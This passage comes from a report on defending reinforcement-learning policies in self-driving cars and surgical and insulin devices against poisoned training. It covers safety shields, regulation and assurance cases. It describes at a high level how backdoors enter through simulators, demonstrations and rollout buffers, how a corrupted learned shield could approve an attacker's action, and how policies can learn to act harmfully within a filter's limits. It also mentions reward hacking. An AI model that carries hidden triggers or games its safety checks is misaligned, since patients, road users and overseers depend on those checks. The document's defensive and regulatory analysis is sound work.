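Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built such a filter for surgical policies trained with RL or imitation. It keeps the instrument out of spheres and cylinders that represent delicate anatomy, and keeps it close to positions from the demonstrations. In simulation, unfiltered policies often entered these zones in every trial of the tightest tasks. The researchers report that with the filter, violation rates were near zero in simulation and on a da Vinci Research Kit, and that the policies still completed most tasks.

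Their filter predicts the arm's movement with a neural network trained on demonstrations, so poisoned demonstrations could affect it too. False demonstrations near a vessel would also enlarge the area where the instrument may go, although the no-go zone would still apply. A visual trigger couldn't affect the filter directly, because the filter receives only the instrument's position and angle. The safety proof holds only if the prediction errors stay within the limits the researchers measured.

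### How far behind the next car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that engineers can check mathematically. One rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ (2bᵣ) − v_f² ÷ (2b_f)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at bᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

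Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear car at its starting speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² ÷ 8 | 57.8 m |
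| Front car braking | 20² ÷ 16 | −25.0 m |
| Safe distance | | 43.2 m |

The formula already allows for half a second of full acceleration, which a backdoored policy might cause before a safeguard overrides it. A safeguard that takes over within 0.1 seconds would need only 28.5 metres.

In the insurance-fraud attack from *Stop-and-Go*, the car accelerated when it was 2.2 metres behind a slower vehicle. With the same response time and braking limits as in the table, the safe distance at those speeds is 5.8 metres. A shield using this rule would have started braking earlier.

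The rule applies no matter how the developer trained the policy, so it doesn't have to change after retraining. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), including one for cars driving towards each other. According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), companies have used RSS in driver-assistance systems and pilot self-driving projects.

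### Limits on movement, force and dose

Medical devices can have similar limits. A workspace limit keeps the instrument inside a region the surgeon has approved. If someone takes half a second to stop the instrument, a speed limit of 5 mm/s means it travels at most 2.5 mm in that time, compared with 10 mm at 20 mm/s. If tissue has a stiffness of 0.3 N/mm, a force limit of 1.5 N stops the tip after it has pressed in 5 mm. The three limits cover different hazards, because a slow movement inside the approved region can still press too hard.

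Drug delivery needs a limit on the total as well as on each dose. In the earlier insulin example, the corrupted policy delivered 0.2 units an hour too much. Suppose the patient needs 1 unit an hour and the pump may deliver no more than 5.5 units in five hours. The excess is then at most 0.5 units instead of 1, and glucose falls from 110 to 85 mg/dL rather than to 60. But a patient who needs more insulin than usual that night would get too little, so a clinician has to be able to raise the limit.

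### Tests on driving and robot policies

Ascari and colleagues tested their shield in a simulated city grid, where an agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. The shielded agent committed 87% fewer safety violations during training than an unshielded agent, and 83% fewer than a safe RL agent that used an adjustable cost penalty. All three agents chose from the same manoeuvres. The researchers assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors made no errors.

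*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested shields in the CARLA driving simulator when information about another car arrived late. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario, and intervened earlier when the delay was longer. Shielding worked less well in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), where some simulated cars still crashed. The paper gives the collision rate in medium traffic as 0.05 but also as 2 crashes in 400 runs, which would be 0.005.

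*FAITH* (2026) describes a learned safety filter that ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. When someone pushed the robot lightly, it regained its balance without touching nearby boxes. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

These tests show that shields can prevent ordinary mistakes, but none used a backdoored policy. Simulated results may also be too favourable. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that many simulations leave out steering and braking errors and therefore overestimate safety margins.

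### Shared perception and wrong models

A shield is much less independent if it uses the same perception system as the policy. If that system misses a stopped lorry, neither the policy nor the distance rule will brake. A glucose-based dose limit has the same problem when the sensor reads too high. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. One of them could provide the shield's data.

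Even with correct observations, the shield's assumptions may be wrong. If worn brakes slow the rear car at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance in the RSS example rises from 43 to 62 metres, but the shield would still allow a gap of 43 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 48 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed.

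Learned shields have a more serious weakness because an attacker may be able to corrupt them too. Ascari and colleagues use a network to estimate the safety of a manoeuvre, and *FAITH* also relies on a learned estimate. Suppose a developer trains such a network in a simulator that contains Daze. When the trigger appears and the agent chooses "go", the simulator doesn't carry out the command, so no crash follows. A network that learns only from outcomes could therefore rate "go" as safe when the trigger is present. It might even rate "wait" as dangerous, because waiting leads to a loss of control. The shield would then approve the attacker's action and block the right one. None of these studies tests this combination, but the risk is a strong reason to build the shield from separate data and software.

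### Harm within the limits

A car can cause traffic jams, as the other backdoor in *Stop-and-Go* does, without getting too close to the vehicle in front. A rule about following distance also doesn't stop a car from turning left off the road, so the shield needs a rule about road edges too. In surgery, a gripper can release a retractor while staying within every limit on position, speed and force.

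A policy can also learn to work around its safety filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that train with such a filter and learn to avoid actions that it would override. This is useful when the rewards are correct, but if they are false, a policy could learn in the same way to take harmful actions that the filter permits. A developer can make this harder by adding rules for specific hazards, such as requiring the surgeon's confirmation before the gripper opens.

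### When no safe action remains

A shield that blocks an action needs a safe one to replace it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway, where no action can guarantee that it won't be hit. Braking may avoid the car in front but cause a collision from behind. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that steering can sometimes prevent a crash when braking can't, so a shield that can only brake may fail to prevent some avoidable crashes. But steering needs a more complicated fallback controller, which is harder to verify.

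When *FAITH* finds no safe action, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted peak harm. That is better than doing nothing, but the prediction comes from a learned network and is not guaranteed to be right. In surgery, the safest response changes as the operation proceeds, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the arm should hold, withdraw or hand over to the surgeon at each stage.

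### Too much caution

A developer can make a shield safer by assuming worse behaviour from others, but this makes the device less useful. If a car had to allow for the vehicle in front stopping instantly, the safe distance in the RSS example would rise from 43 to 68 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap and the car would keep slowing down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these assumptions at reasonable values.

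Better-timed interventions can reduce the conflict. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield in simulated traffic. The shield intervened when a situation was about to become unsafe, instead of always enforcing a large gap. It sharply reduced collisions, even though cars often got closer to each other than they did without it.

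Users may want to switch off an overcautious shield that keeps interrupting, but doing so can leave them worse off than if they had never used one. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a simulated robot policy trained only with a safety filter performed well with the filter but much worse without it. The filter had corrected the policy's dangerous actions during training, so the policy had not learned to avoid them.

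## What regulators and safety standards require

The law may not require developers to build a shield, check signatures or search a finished policy for backdoors. Few rules for cars and medical devices mention data poisoning. Most require general cybersecurity, and the manufacturer and its assessors decide whether that includes the data, simulators and machines used in training.

### Vehicle rules

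UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity in the EU, Japan and many other countries. Manufacturers need an approved cybersecurity management system before they can sell a new type of car. The regulation lists threats to servers, communications, software updates and the vehicle's own data and code, but it does not mention training data.

It does make manufacturers responsible for managing risks from contracted suppliers. These would include the data-labelling company in Chen and colleagues' attack, in which two passing vehicles made the car turn left. A Daze backdoor would reach a developer through a free simulator. The requirement less clearly covers the simulator's creator, because the creator has no contract with the developer.

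Several technical standards cover related ground. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

| Standard | Subject | Treatment of corrupted training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles | general; developers can include training data among the things to protect |
| ISO 21448 | hazards that arise when a function has no fault but performs inadequately | excludes cybersecurity threats |
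| ISO/PAS 8800 | safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data | mainly errors and gaps in data; largely leaves attacks to cybersecurity standards |
| UL 4600 | safety cases for autonomous products | covers machine learning and security planning; leaves security methods to other standards |

A backdoor can go untested if the security team, which applies ISO/SAE 21434, and the team that studies inadequate performance under ISO 21448 each leave it to the other. The backdoor starts with an attack, which is the security team's responsibility. But the resulting car has working sensors and brakes and a policy that sometimes chooses badly, which looks like a performance problem.

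A UN forum adopted rules specifically for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation before it takes effect, so Regulation 185 was not yet binding in October 2026. The US does not apply UN Regulations, but it takes part in the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation.

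According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after sale than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This suits the problem because a backdoored car would pass a fixed test that doesn't include its trigger. But a safety case covers corrupted training only if the manufacturer or assessor raises it. The summary of the parallel regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulated, track and road testing but doesn't mention training data or poisoning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group is due to draft at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, and the forum has already received comments about AI in vehicles.

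### Medical-device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity risks that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is a recommendation, however, and manufacturers may meet the law in other ways.

The FDA's separate, more general cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a device. That list would not include Vyas and colleagues' malicious rollout buffer, which runs only during training. To cover training, a manufacturer could keep a second list of the simulator, learning library, datasets and any weights taken from other models.

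Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. A "predetermined change control plan" describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they carry. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Suppose a plan allows a dosing policy to learn from new hospital records every six months. Poisoned records could enter at any update, so the plan needs checks on the records as well as on the policy's performance.

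The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in risk management and information security, but it doesn't mention poisoning.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that FDA guidance focuses on gradual changes in performance rather than resistance to attack, and that the EU's device rules and AI Act have no specific requirements for adversarial testing. They want regulators to require such tests before approval, monitoring for signs of poisoning afterwards, and reports of suspected tampering. The AI Act does require protection against poisoning, so their criticism of it is fair only if it refers to tests.

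### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many safety components of regulated products. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training dataset (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context.

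Some attacks on RL fit these definitions better than others. The false driving records in *BAFFLE* are clearly data poisoning. A downloaded base model is a pre-trained component, and so, arguably, is the training partner that loses on purpose. Neither a simulator that contains Daze nor a malicious rollout buffer is a dataset or a pre-trained component. A manufacturer who read the list narrowly could overlook both, but a regulator could still expect protection against them, because the Act introduces its list with "shall include", so other measures may also be necessary.

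The Act's data quality rules leave a similar gap. They apply to training, validation and testing datasets "whenever such data sets are used". A policy that learns online in a simulator may never have a fixed training dataset, so the rules may not cover the simulator that produces all of its experience.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in how Article 15 deals with robustness and cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers often treat accidental and deliberate changes to training data as one robustness problem, but the Act covers errors and attacks in separate provisions. The junction car's collision penalty of −40 would be a robustness problem if a developer typed it by mistake and a cybersecurity problem if an attacker set it, and the developer may not know which happened.

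Neither the Act nor the technical standards specify how much protection is enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late arrival of those standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules.

### Different treatment for cars and medical devices

The Act sorts regulated products into two lists, Sections A and B of Annex I. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 will apply directly to a surgical robot or insulin pump whose AI qualifies as high-risk. Cars are in Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply, and Article 15 is not among them. The EU intends to add matching requirements to each sector's laws "in due course". Until it does, a car manufacturer has no direct duty under the Act to guard against data poisoning.

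Under the European Union's Omnibus, these are the dates that matter:

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in Section A products, including medical devices |

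The Commission may limit some requirements for medical devices, including Article 15, but only where device law gives equal or better protection. The present device rules don't mention poisoning, so it would be hard to argue that they match Article 15's protection against it.

Devices already on sale also get an exemption. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Retraining the robot's policy could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

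The two lists can change. The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes industrial robot arms, from Section A to Section B and requires matching rules in machinery law by August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). If the proposal became law, Article 15 would no longer apply directly to surgical robots either.

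### NIST's advice on mitigation

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI that also describes defences for each type of attack. Using it is voluntary, but it gives manufacturers and assessors a common vocabulary.

For backdoors, these defences include cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model and using methods that come with certificates. The taxonomy also discusses theoretical work on backdoors that nobody could find by examining the finished model. It recommends guarding against those by controlling who has access to the model throughout its development and vetting components from outside suppliers.

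An assessor who accepts this advice needs more than a clean scan to approve a policy. The manufacturer must also show where the policy came from and what would stop it from doing harm if both the vetting and the scan had failed.

### An assurance case for the junction car

An assurance case puts such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless car with an RL policy that chooses "wait" or "go" at junctions, the top claim is that corrupted training cannot lead to unacceptable harm. This claim is testable only if the developer says which attackers it covers. In this example, it covers anyone who corrupts one outside source or one machine used for training, but not someone who also controls the shield.

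| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources: the simulator, data, software and borrowed weights are what they should be | signatures, provenance records, code review, comparison with a second simulator | a trusted supplier can sign a poisoned file; nobody appears to have published a trial of the simulator comparison against Daze |
| Training: the learner received correct observations and rewards | logs made at the source and compared with what reached the learner; a trusted copy of the reward code run on another machine | Daze plants a backdoor with correctly computed rewards |
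| Finished policy: it has no dangerous response to a trigger | searches for triggers, monitoring of unusual behaviour, certificates from policies that vote | each detector works on some triggers only; certificates cover few altered records |
| Runtime limits: the car stays at the line if the policy wrongly chooses "go" | a verified shield with its own sensors, tested with a deliberately dangerous policy | the sensors may miss a vehicle; the shield's assumptions may be wrong |
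| Updates: every new version meets the same claims | all checks repeated for each version; crash logs that include the preceding seconds | an earlier version kept as a fallback may contain the same backdoor |

The runtime subclaim is the easiest to test, because engineers don't need to know the trigger. Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to cross. A crossing vehicle at 15 m/s covers 60 metres in that time, so the shield should block "go" whenever such a vehicle is within 60 metres plus a margin. To test this, engineers can replace the learned policy with one that chooses "go" at every step. If the shield prevents a collision in all of 10,000 independent attempts to cross in front of traffic, its failure rate in those conditions is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

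A backdoored policy could be dangerous by always choosing "go", but also by starting across during a real gap and then choosing "wait", which would stop the car in the path of the next vehicle. The tests have to include this second case, and the shield needs a rule that the car must clear the junction once it has entered. With only two actions, engineers can test most of the harmful combinations. A surgical arm that moves continuously in several directions has far more such combinations, so the same subclaim would be harder to support.

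The five subclaims also need to be independent. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance that a corrupted source gets through, a 50% chance that the detectors then miss the backdoor, and a 2% chance that the shield fails to stop the dangerous action. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But if the developer used the same corrupted simulator to train the policy, supply the detectors' clean data and build the shield, one corruption could defeat all three. The chance could then be as high as 1 in 100. These figures are invented. A real attacker would look for the weakest route instead of leaving failures to chance, so evidence that the shield came from separate people, data and software may be worth more than another detector.

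### What AMLAS asks for

Developers can already follow published methods for building a safety case around machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process and reusable patterns of argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a system that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

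Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the method for RL as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. If a check fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

One example uses a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The developers tested the policy before passing it to a separate verification team, whose plan they had not been allowed to see.

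| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |

The targeted trials revealed a weakness the random ones had missed, which is a good argument for a separate verification team. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should return to the data management stage. Even the random trials are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because a result of 60.2% from 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below the required 60%.

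Imrie and colleagues discuss reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by behaving in a way that nobody wanted, but not an attacker. Much of the evidence they ask for would still be useful against one:

- **Sources:** The data management stage asks whether a simulator is accurate, relevant to the real task and complete enough. It doesn't ask who wrote the simulator or whether someone has altered it.
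- **Training:** Developers keep a log of the reward function, network design and software libraries. After an incident, this could show which policies had used a malicious library. The log doesn't show whether the library passed on the correct rewards.
- **Finished policy:** A separate team looks for failures, but the method doesn't require it to search for triggers.
- **Runtime limits:** A shield is an option if the deployment stage reveals failures. A backdoor that stays hidden during that stage would give the team no reason to add one.
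- **Updates:** The team can repeat earlier stages, but the method doesn't specifically require it to check new data or software for tampering.

The verification team is also not fully independent, because the example uses one simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, and describes no second one for verification. If that simulator contained Daze and stopped showing the trigger after training, the verification team would find nothing wrong.

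The formal part of the verification would probably miss a backdoor too. The team uses 5,000 trials to build a simplified model that tracks the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The model doesn't track the trigger, so it would mix triggered episodes with ordinary ones. If the trigger appeared in five of the 5,000 trials and caused a collision each time, the collision rate would rise from 5.8% to at most 5.9%, well within the 10% limit.

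AMLAS-RL could require the missing evidence without a new structure. The team already carries out a hazard analysis at the scoping stage and could extend it to cover deliberate changes to the simulator, data and software. It could also check that the data are authentic, give the verification team a simulator from another source, and test the shield with a dangerous policy even when the real policy has shown no fault.
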